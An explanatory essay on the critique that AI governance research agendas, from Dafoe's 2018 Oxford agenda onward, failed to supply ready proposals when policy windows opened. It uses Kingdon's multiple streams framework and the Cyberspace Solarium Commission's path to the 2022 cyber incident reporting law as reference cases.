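# Critiques that AI governance research agendas miss policymakers' needs and policy windows

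## What a policy window is, and what critics say research agendas get wrong

AI governance covers the rules for building and using artificial intelligence, and the study of what those rules should be. Legislatures, regulators and treaty bodies make some of these rules, and AI companies write others for themselves. Since 2018 researchers have published research agendas, which list questions they urge others to answer and explain why. The best-known early one, Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, came out of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2018. Dafoe later argued that such research is valuable mainly for the expertise and networks it builds, and less for its answers.

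University centres, think tanks and small non-profits write most of the agendas. Philanthropists fund much of the work, most prominently Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), and governments and AI companies fund some of it. The natural readers are other researchers, such as doctoral students looking for a topic, and grantmakers deciding what to fund. Policymakers may read an agenda too, but a list of open questions is of little help to a legislator who has to vote on a bill next month.

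Critics of the agendas say researchers missed the moments when governments were ready to act. Defenders say the early work trained people and prepared ideas that later entered law. Both sides rely on the political science concept of a policy window.

### Kingdon's three streams

A policy window is a short period in which officials are willing and able to act on a problem. The term comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed people working on federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s and published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984. He wanted to know why an idea could sit unused in Washington for years before Congress suddenly began working on it. His answer was the multiple streams framework. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) sets out the framework and four decades of amendments by other scholars. The framework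 has three streams, which run separately most of the time.

The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to think government should address. A condition can last for decades without becoming a problem in this sense. Companies may keep quiet about being hacked, for instance, without any official caring until a statistic, a complaint about an existing programme or a disaster draws attention to it.

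In the policy stream, specialists (civil servants, academics, legislative staff, think-tank analysts) write, criticize and recombine proposals, mostly out of public view. The proposals that survive tend to be technically workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to adopt them. The politics stream consists of elections, appointments, lobbying and shifts in the public mood.

A window opens when something happens in the problem stream or the politics stream, such as an accident or a change of government. Someone, whom Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, then has to join the three streams. This person uses their time and reputation to attach a favoured proposal to the current problem and to persuade politicians that both deserve attention. If this works, the proposal gets onto the agenda; otherwise attention moves on and the window closes. Attention usually shifts before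 anyone can draft a proposal, so the proposal generally has to exist before the event that creates demand for it. Some windows are at least predictable, such as those opened by an annual budget or an expiring law.

Later scholars have refined the idea of a policy window in ways that matter for AI. According to Signé, Thomas Birkland found that a crisis does not open a window by itself. Much depends on whether the cause of the harm is clear and whether organised groups are ready to use it. Nicole Herweg and colleagues distinguish an agenda window, which produces a proposal, from a decision window, in which party numbers and vetoes determine whether it passes, so even good research may help produce a proposal that then fails.

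Analysts also risk seeing policy windows everywhere, because Kingdon's concepts are so flexible that, in hindsight, every law seems to have had one. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) complains that most scholars apply the framework superficially, without connecting its concepts to their evidence. It is safest to treat the framework as a list of things to look for.

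### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

A case from cybersecurity illustrates how a policy window works, and people who want AI proposals ready before a crisis have begun to cite it. Congress chartered the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in the 2019 defence authorisation act and asked it for a strategy against serious cyberattacks and the legislation needed to carry it out. Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher chaired it. After more than 300 interviews, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) published its report in March 2020, with more than 75 recommendations and an appendix of draft bills. According to its *Model Legislative Text*, the commission's staff supplied 52 separate legislative proposals.

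Recommendation 5.2.2 was for a national law on reporting cyber incidents. The commissioners wrote that the government had no mandate to collect such information systematically. They wanted Congress to let the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice require reports from operators of critical infrastructure, such as pipelines, power and hospitals. The two departments would work out with industry which incidents had to be reported, and regulators would not be allowed to use a report to punish the company that filed it.

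Nine months later, in December 2020, the SolarWinds breach became public. Hackers whom the US government tied to Russian intelligence had hidden code in an update to widely used network software and used it to get into federal agencies. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its fuel line to the East Coast. Opening a hearing that year on a cyber incident reporting bill, Representative Yvette Clarke said that her committee's oversight of SolarWinds had revealed gaps in federal authorities and policies (U.S. House, *Stakeholder Perspectives on the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act*). Her bill had one Democratic and two Republican cosponsors. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA).

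So a text was ready in the policy stream, two attacks had created the problem, and a bipartisan group in Congress provided the political support. The law still came fifteen months after the SolarWinds disclosure. Another of the Commission's proposals, the creation of the Office of the National Cyber Director, went through faster and without a crisis. The annual defence bill, which Congress always passes, was a sufficient window for it. Both chambers had passed the fiscal 2021 bill, which created the office, days before the SolarWinds breach became public.

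In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm compares this crisis with two other American ones. Treasury officials had sketched a bank rescue months before Congress passed one in the autumn of 2008. Existing surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

gabsherm concedes that all three laws came out of relationships inside government, and this limits the lesson a good deal. The Solarium Commission was an official body. Congress had asked for its advice, and legislators sat on it. One of the commissioners, Representative James Langevin, was in the room for Clarke's hearing. A university institute that posts a paper on its website has none of these advantages. The case is good evidence that drafted text gets used when the people who prepared it also have votes. It is weak evidence about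 what outsiders can achieve with the same quality of text.

### What the 80 percent figure counts

gabsherm also writes that the government implemented roughly 80% of the Commission's recommendations over the following five years. The likely source is FDD's *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (2024). FDD is the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that publishes the yearly tally. But its 80% combined the recommendations that were "fully implemented" with those "nearing implementation", and the fully implemented share was 48%.

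FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) uses fairly generous definitions. A recommendation counts as implemented once a law containing it has passed, or once the executive has issued an order or taken other definitive action. It counts as nearing implementation if it is in a bill with a clear path to approval, or if the government has partly carried it out. Some of the 80% was therefore legislation that Congress had not yet passed.

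The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Annual Assessments* record the combined share rising from about 35% in 2021 to nearly 70% in September 2023 and 80% a year later, but in October 2025 FDD put it at 69%, with 35% of recommendations fully implemented and 34% nearing implementation. That means about 29 of the original 82 recommendations were fully implemented, down from about 39. FDD blamed the fall partly on cuts to cyber diplomacy and science programmes and on the lack of stable leadership at key agencies. Angus King and Mark Montgomery, the Commission's executive director, signed the 2025 report. Because people who helped write the recommendations are also assessing their progress, the reported fall is more believable than the earlier rise.

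CIRCIA shows that a measure can be called "implemented" before it takes effect. The act left the details to Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In April 2024, CISA proposed a rule that would give companies 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Industry objected to the scope, the cost and the overlap with other reporting duties. CISA missed the statutory deadline for the final rule and then a target of September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), the review was still under way on 11 November. More than four and a half years after Congress passed the law, the duty to report was not yet in effect.

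### What it means for an official to use research

Carol Weiss, an American sociologist, spent much of the 1970s showing that research usually doesn't influence policy by having its proposals made directly into law, as people assume when they measure influence by counting recommendations. In *Research for Policy's Sake* (1977) and *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), she distinguished several things that people call "use", two of which matter most here.

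In instrumental use, an official facing a decision lacks some piece of knowledge, research supplies it, and the official acts on it. Weiss thought this rare. More often, she argued, research works through what she called enlightenment, which later writers tend to call conceptual use. Ideas and ways of framing a problem gradually reach officials through advisers, journalists and conferences, until officials take them for granted and could not name a study they came from. FDD claims this kind of influence for the Commission when it credits the Commission with policies that followed its general strategy but not any particular recommendation.

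Conceptual use is a comforting idea for researchers because it lets them count almost any paper as having mattered. But Weiss recognized that nobody checks the quality of the research that gradually enters policymakers' thinking this way, so oversimplified and outdated findings spread as easily as sound ones.

Nathan Caplan, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, asked why use of either kind is so patchy. He and his colleagues interviewed about 200 senior federal officials in the 1970s. In his "two communities" account, published in 1979, researchers and officials live in separate worlds with different values, rewards and languages. Researchers earn standing by telling their peers something new, even if it takes years, while officials need something they can defend within days and can't end a decision by calling for more research, as a paper can. Each group finds the other somewhat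 irresponsible, though both are acting reasonably given their jobs. If Caplan is right, better papers alone won't close the gap.

### Five complaints

Three complaints about AI governance agendas tend to arrive together, and they call for different cures.

One criticism is that the research is too abstract. Perry and Uuk (2019) made an early version of this case in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*. They wrote that research so far had mostly asked what the problems were and what should be done about them, with few studies of how policies get made. As an example, they took a proposal from the literature for a surveillance AI that would watch for anyone building a superintelligence, and called it "Policy X". They asked whether a government could pass it, whether it would still work after going through the legislature and the agencies, and whether the surveillance would spread to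 other uses. They also pointed out that the politics depend on the kind of policy. A basic income to cushion automation would split a whole country, while safety standards would mostly occupy regulators, experts and firms. They wanted a new subfield to study these questions. The defence is that an agenda is supposed to be abstract, because nobody can draft a clause before knowing what it is for, but this holds only if somebody does the drafting later.

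A second complaint is that the research is too slow. A US Congress lasts two years, and any bills it hasn't passed by then expire. Publication can be quick, as Perry and Uuk's own paper went from submission to print in 33 days. But researchers take longer to choose a question and work out an answer, so a team that begins when a policy window opens will probably finish after it closes.

Critics also complain that researchers answered questions nobody in office had asked. A proposal can be concrete and on time and still go unread because of this. The Solarium Commission avoided the problem because Congress had set its questions. Outsiders do face it, and officials listen selectively. Signé cites a 2024 study of social media and Congress by Daniel Schiff, which found that public attention to AI shifted legislators' attention when people discussed the economy but not when they discussed ethics.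 One reply to the complaint is that officials cannot ask about a risk they have never heard of, and researchers who wait for a request will never get ahead of events. The strength of the complaint depends largely on how well the questions officials ask in quiet times predict the ones they will ask in a crisis. For a fast-moving technology, they may predict them poorly.

Two rival diagnoses locate the problem elsewhere. gabsherm thinks research is no longer the bottleneck, because think tanks and advocacy groups have already produced the raw material but lack standing with the staff who draft bills. Industry, by the same account, has more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a Washington advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, agrees that too few people carry proposals to policymakers but doubts that the proposals are finished. He calls policies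 "orphaned" when somebody has published them but nobody has drafted them in full or taken them to a decision-maker. Funders should pay for advocates if the drafts are done, but otherwise those advocates will have nothing to hand over at meetings.

The other rival view is that advocates acted too early, pressing for binding rules before most officials saw a problem. Its proponents say this used up goodwill, gave opponents time to organise and risked writing into law a measure that the technology would soon make obsolete. Kingdon's work offers a defence here too. He described a long "softening up", in which years of speeches, papers and failed bills make an idea familiar before its window opens. But a premature campaign looks the same as useful softening up while it is happening, and sometimes even later events do not show which it was.

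### Four questions, and the problem of proof

The cases in the following sections run from 2018 to 2026, and the same four questions apply to each.

1. Was a usable text ready, detailed enough for an official to adopt with little further work?
2. Had an official asked for it?
3. Who carried it to the people with the power to act?
4. Did the result last, in the sense of duties that actually bind somebody?

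Each complaint predicts a different pattern of answers. If the work was too abstract, there will be an official willing to act but no text to act on. If research is no longer the bottleneck, there should be good texts that nobody promoted. If a measure came too early, there should be a text that someone promoted to a legislature that saw no problem.

The answers still won't establish that research caused anything, because a paper can precede a law without causing it. This is true even of CIRCIA, for which the records are unusually good. The idea was older than the Commission, and *Breaking the Silence in Cyberspace* (P'ng, 2025) refers to many earlier incident-reporting requirements. JD Supra's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act*, a law-firm note, presents the act as a response to Colonial Pipeline. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident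 reporting rule in September* (2026) adds SolarWinds and the fear of cyberattacks linked to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Industry also had input on the text. Inside Cybersecurity quoted a retail trade group's spokesman who was pleased that lawmakers had "listened to the concerns of retail and other industries".

Comparing the texts of CIRCIA and recommendation 5.2.2 is more informative than comparing their dates. CIRCIA keeps the Commission's focus on critical infrastructure and its bar on regulators using a report against the company that filed it. But it gives the job to CISA alone, whereas the Commission wanted the Department of Justice involved. It also covers ransom payments, which the recommendation did not mention and which the Colonial Pipeline attack had made notorious. It seems that the Commission influenced the shape of the law, while the attacks explain why Congress acted when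 it did and why it added ransom payments. Congress might well have passed a similar law without the Commission, but there is no way to know.

The inference is even harder to make with AI papers. Researchers have published so many proposals that almost any law will resemble one of them, so people who count only the resemblances will overestimate influence. A paper and a law may both be reactions to the same new product. Officials also sometimes decide first and look for a supporting study afterwards, which Weiss listed as a distinct, political use of research. The researchers and funders best placed to describe a paper's influence have reasons to overstate it.

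Stronger evidence that a paper influenced a law includes a request that predates the paper, distinctive wording or an odd number that reappears in the statute, and a drafter with nothing to gain who says where a clause came from. This evidence can only show instrumental use, however. Conceptual use, in which research changes how officials think, leaves hardly any trace, so a lack of evidence does not show that the research was useless. This gives defenders of early research an unearned advantage, since claims of conceptual use are very hard to refute. Defenders can make such a claim testable by specifying, with dates, who learned what from the research, which office they later held, and what they did there that a colleague without that background would not have done.

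## The 2018 Oxford research agenda and its defence

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, asked readers to imagine that a year from now a leading AI lab sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, the lab could build systems within 6 to 24 months that outdo people at cyber-operations, persuasion, strategy or perhaps AI research. He defined the governance problem as preparing for this scenario and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI. The scenario describes a window of a sort, but its timing depends on a lab's progress rather than a legislature's calendar.

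Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, wrote the agenda while directing the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a very small group that was then part of the Future of Humanity Institute. He counted "almost a dozen of us" in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview with the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours that he gave while still working on the agenda. He also thought time might be short. The abstract of his Stanford talk, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, calls the deadline for solutions unknown but "plausibly impending".

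### Three clusters of questions

Dafoe divided the field into three clusters and compared each to a part of building a city. Work on the technical landscape, like studying the price and strength of steel, covers what AI systems might be able to do, how quickly they might get there, and how much it would cost to make them safe. AI politics, like the quarrels between developers, residents and businesses, covers unemployment, surveillance, trade rivalry, war and the danger of a race in which each competitor skimps on safety. Ideal governance, like the city's master plan, covers the institutions people would build if they could cooperate well enough. Dafoe called this cluster the least developed, both in his document and among people working on AI governance.

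The published agenda has no cluster on policy, although one sentence mentions a "later study" of politics, ideal governance and policy. Dafoe (2019) did list "Policy" as a fourth heading in slides for a talk, and described it as translating long-term goals into concrete near-term actions.

### What an official of 2018 could have done with the answers

Some of the questions had a practical use from the start. Dafoe asked whether anyone could measure the main inputs to AI research (computing power, talent, data, insight and money) and how they were spread across companies and countries. A commerce ministry could have ordered a survey to find out. He cited an estimate by two OpenAI researchers that the computation behind leading AI systems was doubling every three and a half months, and this line of work later contributed to compute thresholds. He also asked which legal tools a state could use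 to close off AI research or take control of AI companies. An answer would be an inventory of existing powers, which government lawyers know how to use.

A legislator could have drafted protections for whistleblowers in 2018 without waiting for researchers to settle how hard the safety problem is, although Dafoe listed them among the arrangements that might depend on the answer.

Other questions could at most have changed how an official thought. For example, Dafoe asked whether races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. He found this plausible, but also pointed to an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart. The answer might change what a defence planner worries about, which would be conceptual use, but the planner would have no specific action to take.

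The agenda's questions about international institutions fall between those policymakers could use and those they could not. Dafoe described four kinds of agency: the weakest would only set safety standards, the second would also rule on violations and authorise sanctions, the third would enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would control the dangerous technology outright. He asked what could persuade great powers to give up that much power, but no official in 2018 could have acted on the answer. He considered the weakest version "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible", and a diplomat could have taken it up, but the agenda gives it only two sentences. The question of what humanity's common values are is the least useful to a ministry.

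The complaint that the agenda was too abstract is about half right. Someone in government might have used the answers to a fair number of its questions, but Dafoe did not say who. He wrote in the abstract that leaders of governments and firms were "asking for policy guidance", but did not specify which leaders or what they wanted to know.

His advice on choosing a topic also steered researchers away from such users. He told them to prefer questions that were important, tractable and neglected, and he counted a question as important if, among other things, it directly informed an urgent policy decision. But he thought a question was more likely to be neglected if answering it did not directly and exclusively add to somebody's profit or power. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid repeating work that companies and governments will pay for anyway, but it also discourages work on questions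 that already have a client. He suggested that perhaps the simplest rule was to begin with the questions that "most grab you".

Dafoe says in the preface that the document is meant to orient researchers, and he never presented it as a brief for officials. He adds that it can feel like a "firehose" and that nobody should expect strong advice from it about what to do first.

### Perry and Uuk's missing subfield

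Eight months later, Perry and Uuk published their objection that the field neglected how policies get made. They granted that Dafoe had touched on this in a few places, such as his remarks on the power of public opinion and the risk that institutions drift from their purpose. They proposed a subfield called "AI policymaking strategy" and went through the standard stages of the policy cycle to show what its researchers would do.

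At the start of the policy cycle, the way people frame a problem limits the solutions they will consider. A city that treats disabled people's difficulty getting around as a transport problem buys some special vans, but one that treats it as a civil rights problem has to refit its buses and subways. Perry and Uuk wanted researchers to study framings of AI in the same way and to find indicators that politicians would care about, such as the spread of autonomous weapons. To show how much labels matter, they gave the example of campaigners who got little press for warning of "armed quadcopters" until they renamed them "slaughterbots" and released a short film. They also worried that a catalogue of AI failures, which might draw attention to the risk, could instead stigmatise the technology and produce bad rules.

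On policy formulation, they asked where proposals should come from. Their candidates included the White House, congressional leaders, agencies, interest groups and temporary bodies that investigate one subject. They suggested that people worried about AI might do well to press for more of these temporary bodies. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission was one, and it later did what they had hoped for.

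Whether a policy is adopted depends on coalitions. Perry and Uuk drew on a theory in which groups of officials, lobbyists and experts hold together for years because they share beliefs. Beliefs about rules and procedures are a better target than beliefs about human nature or the role of the state, because they change fairly easily and the others hardly ever do. Most legislators lack the time to study a bill, so they follow a few colleagues and experts they trust. Researchers could find out who these trusted people are and what the drawbacks of allying with one camp or another would be.

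They drew conditions for successful implementation from earlier studies of laws that worked. A law should rest on a sound theory of how its targets will behave and give unambiguous instructions. It also needs skilled, committed managers and continued support from organised groups after it passes. They admitted that AI risk fits these conditions poorly because many of the harms have not happened yet, whereas noise pollution is easy to identify and measure. Researchers would need to break AI risk into problems concrete enough for an agency to handle.

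Evaluation, the last stage, requires distinguishing outputs (an agency inspects a lab) from outcomes (the lab becomes safer). Perry and Uuk asked how reduced risk could be measured. They warned that agencies may resist a study that could show their programme failing, and that politicians want results before the next election.

Much of this holds up and is useful to somebody planning a campaign, but the paper has weaknesses, some of which Perry and Uuk listed themselves. Political scientists have criticised the model of tidy stages because it doesn't explain what causes a policy to move from one stage to the next. Perry and Uuk also left out international policy, which takes up much of Dafoe's agenda, so their objection applies mainly to the domestic part. They worked from academic literature and drafted no policy measure of their own. The paper is also partly a research agenda itself, since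 it ends with nearly forty questions for future research.

### Dafoe's case for research as training

In September 2020 Dafoe published his case for this kind of research. He didn't address Perry and Uuk by name, but his argument is the best reply to them and to most later critics.

He reasoned that at some point people, who may be lab researchers, chief executives, generals, diplomats or heads of state, will make very important decisions about AI. Research helps if it creates assets that improve those decisions. A written answer is one such asset. Others include an adviser whom the decision-maker already trusts, or a shared sense of the danger among rivals.

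In what Dafoe called the product model, funders pay for research to answer a specific question. Vaccine research during the COVID-19 pandemic fits this model well, because everybody knew what the product was and wanted it. Dafoe thought the model was popular partly because researchers have to tell funders a concrete story about what a grant will deliver.

His alternative was the field-building model. He guessed that around 80% of the value of AI governance research came from things other than the written product. Doing the research makes people more competent, brings in experts from other disciplines, gives thoughtful people the standing to be heard, enlarges the network, and lets senior researchers train junior ones and place them in jobs. He added that most people should still aim to write good papers, because that is how to get these benefits. Governments follow the same logic when they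 fund basic science. They choose projects on scientific merit, but publicly justify the spending largely by the trained workforce and new companies that result.

The argument depends on uncertainty about what form advanced AI will take. Dafoe distinguished three pictures: one or a few superintelligent agents, an ecology of AI systems, or a general-purpose technology like electricity that changes everything around it. If the first picture is right and such agents are near, it makes sense to concentrate on the few labs that might build them. Under the other two, danger could arise in many more situations, such as a destabilised nuclear balance, extreme inequality or surveillance states, and nobody can write a plan for each. Dafoe expected that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years ahead would almost certainly fail. But the people who had tried to write one would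 understand the problem better than anyone else and could produce a plan that fitted the circumstances when the time came.

He illustrated this with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs before the First World War and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early on that the world would need to control them. But the attempt to control them in 1945 and 1946 depended on details no one could have foreseen, including Soviet espionage, business interests and the personalities of a few men. The most serious American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves nearly stopped it, and Bernard Baruch, who presented it to the world, distorted it.

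This example supports Dafoe on the value of having experts in the room, but it is less persuasive because the plan still failed. The Solarium Commission's blueprint for cyber incident reporting is a counterexample, since much of it became law two years later. However, officials already understood that problem fairly well, and two years isn't "many". Dafoe's claim seems right for treaties on technology that does not yet exist, but doubtful for ordinary domestic rules about reporting, testing or whistleblowing, which a government could have wanted at any time.

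Dafoe partly conceded this in a footnote, where he wrote that the product model becomes more suitable as a problem comes into focus, grows urgent and demands a written solution. Critics can fairly hold the field to that standard, under which researchers should have moved towards drafting once governments started looking for rules. The 80% figure is harder to use. Dafoe offered no calculation for it, and he was running an institute whose work looks better under the field-building model than under the product model.

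### The funder's reason for caution

Open Philanthropy had a related reason for funding research ahead of advocacy. *GovAI Annual Report 2018* (Dafoe, 2018) thanks it as a funder, along with the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI governance grants, explained its thinking in posts in 2020 and 2021. He wrote that advocates need an intermediate goal, one that can be achieved in the next few years and makes a good outcome from advanced AI more likely later. He thought so few of these goals were clearly good that advocacy was not safe. For instance, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead.

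If a funder cannot tell whether a goal is good or bad, paying people to pursue it is risky, and it is reasonable to learn more first. But waiting is also risky, because companies and other interest groups keep lobbying while the researchers work, and a policy window may open and close. The case for waiting should also weaken over time. If the research works, the list of clearly good goals should grow, and money should then move to advocates. If a funder still finds almost nothing safe to advocate after many years of research, either the problem is very hard or the research isn't helping.

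### Where the Oxford group went

The field-building claim is hard to test, but evidence could count against it. It would be weakened if most of the early researchers had dropped the subject, or if governments had turned to entirely different people when they eventually wanted help. It would also fail if people with this training did the same things in office as colleagues without it.

Dafoe wrote the acknowledgements in the 2018 agenda before anyone knew how the careers of the people he thanked would turn out, so they are a good place to begin. He thanked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and nobody would credit Oxford with that. But nine of the people he thanked had worked in or closely with the Oxford group around that time.

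Several went to AI companies. Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024. Cullen O'Keefe also joined OpenAI and later moved to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of the British government's AI Safety Institute. Dafoe left for Google DeepMind.

Helen Toner and Remco Zwetsloot joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank in Washington. Toner sat on OpenAI's board until the failed attempt to remove its chief executive in 2023, and Zwetsloot co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in federal agencies and congressional offices. Carrick Flynn ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 and lost the primary. Of the remaining three, Ben Garfinkel stayed and became GovAI's director, Baobao Zhang became a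 professor at Syracuse University, and Brian Tse founded Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing.

This is a striking record for a group of about a dozen, and it shows that the early researchers did not drift away. It is also roughly what Dafoe said he was trying to produce, but it may not show that the research itself had any effect.

These were able, ambitious people who had chosen AI policy before it was fashionable, so they would probably have done well once governments and companies began hiring for such jobs in large numbers, whether or not they had spent time at Oxford. Separating the effect of the training from the effect of selection requires a comparison group, which the list of names does not provide. Applicants whom GovAI shortlisted for its fellowships and then narrowly rejected would be a good one. If they now hold comparable posts at the same rate, the programme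 was good at spotting talent and may have added little to it.

A move to OpenAI or DeepMind is weaker evidence that the research served policymakers than a move to a ministry, because a company's policy staff work for the company. Leung's career most closely fits the model's prediction, since she did early research and later took a senior technical post in government, but one can't tell from her job title what difference the training made.

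### What the field had written by 2023

Dafoe's footnote implies that drafting should have become a larger part of the work as governments grew interested. *Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, offers a way to check this by sorting the field's literature into three kinds. Problem-clarifying work aims to understand the challenge, for example by forecasting AI progress or studying how states have handled other technologies. Option-identifying work maps who could act and by what means. Prescriptive work sets priorities and proposes policies.

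He wrote that most research in the field had gone into reducing uncertainty about the problem, and that there was more organised literature on this than on drafting concrete proposals, but he did not calculate shares. Going by the numbering, 92 of the review's 796 notes, or about 12%, belong to the prescriptive part. This is only a crude measure of how much research was prescriptive, since one note may cite a single paper and another a dozen.

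This should not be read as a simple verdict against the field. Maas estimated that he had captured at best about 70% of the work on many topics, partly because much of it was unpublished. A memo for a minister is more likely to stay private than a paper on forecasting, so a review of published work will tend to understate how much drafting was done for policymakers. Maas also found many named proposals, including eleven for international AI research bodies alone, among them a "CERN for AI" and a UN research organisation. Perry and Uuk's complaint fits the evidence better than the charge that nobody proposed anything. Maas's review has long lists of what legislatures, agencies, courts and companies could do about AI, but its only line on how to influence a legislature recommends advocacy within the legislative process.

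## The search for proposals after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2024

The lists of options that Maas reviewed had their first big test after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Politicians who had shown little interest in AI began asking what to do about it. By the end of 2023, the United States had issued an executive order on AI, Britain had set up an AI safety institute, and the European Union had reached a political deal on an AI law.

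### How official attention rose

In Washington, most of this search happened in 2023. In April the Commerce Department asked for public comments on how to hold AI systems accountable. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. In June Senator Josh Hawley published principles for regulating AI, and Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, promised prompt legislation. The *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* dates the start of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's work to three briefings that summer, which led up to the first classified briefing for all senators solely on AI. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. In late 2023 four senators hosted nine "AI Insight Forums", according to the Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy*.

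In Britain, Rishi Sunak's government at first wanted no new law, and its March 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators. In April it promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce (foundation models are large models adaptable to many uses, like the one behind ChatGPT). In June it chose the investor Ian Hogarth to run the taskforce. In early November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, it launched the AI Safety Institute as the taskforce's successor.

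The EU was already working on the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The proposed duties depended mainly on how people would use a system, so a model with no fixed use was hard to classify. National governments proposed provisions for general-purpose models in December 2022, the European Parliament proposed its own in June 2023, and negotiators reached a deal in December 2023.

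A "ready proposal" would have meant an amendment in Brussels, a work plan in London, which already had money and a taskforce, and a whole bill in Congress. Congress was far from having one. According to an article that Low (2023) reposted in August, government leaders in Washington mostly offered broad ideas or requests for public input. The Senate was not much further along in April 2024, when Mitt Romney and some colleagues published a "Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks" rather than a bill.

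### "Off the shelf"

In early 2024 a blogger writing as jamesw posted *A lot of EA-orientated research doesn't seem sufficiently focused on impact* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and it has supplied much of the funding and staff for AI governance research. jamesw conceded that the months after ChatGPT's release probably weren't the right time for governments to regulate. But to jamesw it seemed "a bad sign" that, after so much funding, there were few if any viable, ready-made proposals for policymakers to implement.

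jamesw attributed this to the movement's culture, saying that it rewards work that looks clever and complicated and that its members enjoy abstract ideas. jamesw wanted more money for research that officials could act on, and for getting it to them. jamesw also anticipated a defence like Dafoe's, that someone who has spent years on a fundamental question will be the expert whom officials call later. jamesw thought this fair, but said that such researchers should still prefer subjects likely to become mainstream.

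jamesw named no organisation, to avoid antagonising anyone, and commenters objected that this made the charge impossible to check. One of them joked that the post was itself too fundamental and not action-guiding enough. Another commenter, who writes AI policies for companies and public bodies, went further and denied that off-the-shelf proposals exist at all, because a workable policy has to take account of too many local factors.

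The second objection is too strong. If "off the shelf" means text that needs little further work, the Solarium Commission's draft bills qualified.

However, the same commenter agreed with jamesw about the larger problem and guessed that almost none of the decision-makers they dealt with read academic research. As a doctoral student, they had asked for travel money to present research to officials at a government event. The university fund refused because the event was not an academic conference, although a year earlier it had paid for a poster at a conference of 35 people.

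### What existed by spring 2023

Readers can check this charge against what researchers and officials had published by then. In the list below, an "idea" names a measure and its purpose. A "detailed proposal" also explains how the measure would work, and a "drafted text" has wording that a legislature or agency could adopt.

- April 2020, detailed proposal. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors recommended ten ways to check what AI developers claim about their systems, including outside audits and bounties for finding bias. They wrote largely for developers, researchers and funders.
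- March 2021, drafted text. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in the same defence act as the Solarium Commission, published its final report with draft legislative language. It dealt mostly with competition with China, military use, talent and research funding.
- April 2021, drafted text. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act.
- August 2021, detailed proposal. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, asked governments to build their own capacity to measure AI systems and listed pilot projects to begin with.
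- February 2022, drafted text. Yvette Clarke, who had also sponsored the House bill on cyber incident reporting, introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act with two senators. It would have made companies assess the effects of automated decisions on, for example, housing, credit and jobs. It expired with that Congress.
- January 2023, finished text. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, as Congress had told it to.
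- March 2023, detailed proposal. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, worked out how inspectors could verify rules on large training runs by monitoring the chips. He did not draft a statute.
- April 2023, ideas. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, listed measures that he thought would reduce the danger from advanced AI.

The list is incomplete, but it shows a fairly clear pattern. Legislators or official bodies wrote all the drafted texts, most of which dealt with discrimination, consumer protection or national competitiveness. There were ideas and a few detailed proposals on the most capable models, the subject that most interested the funders jamesw had in mind. jamesw was wrong if the charge was that nobody had drafted anything on AI, but largely right about work on the most capable models.

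AI policy ideas were plentiful. One database, compiled between mid-2022 and early 2023, began with 443 ideas, gathered partly from private Google documents. The reading list *AI policy ideas* recommended several collections, and by July there was also a *List of lists of government AI policy ideas*.

The strongest evidence for this critique comes from Muehlhauser, who had no obvious reason to disparage the work that Open Philanthropy's grants had funded. He wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of the twelve ideas in enough detail to implement immediately. Experts had begun to draft possible details for most of them, so some of the missing work may have existed in private.

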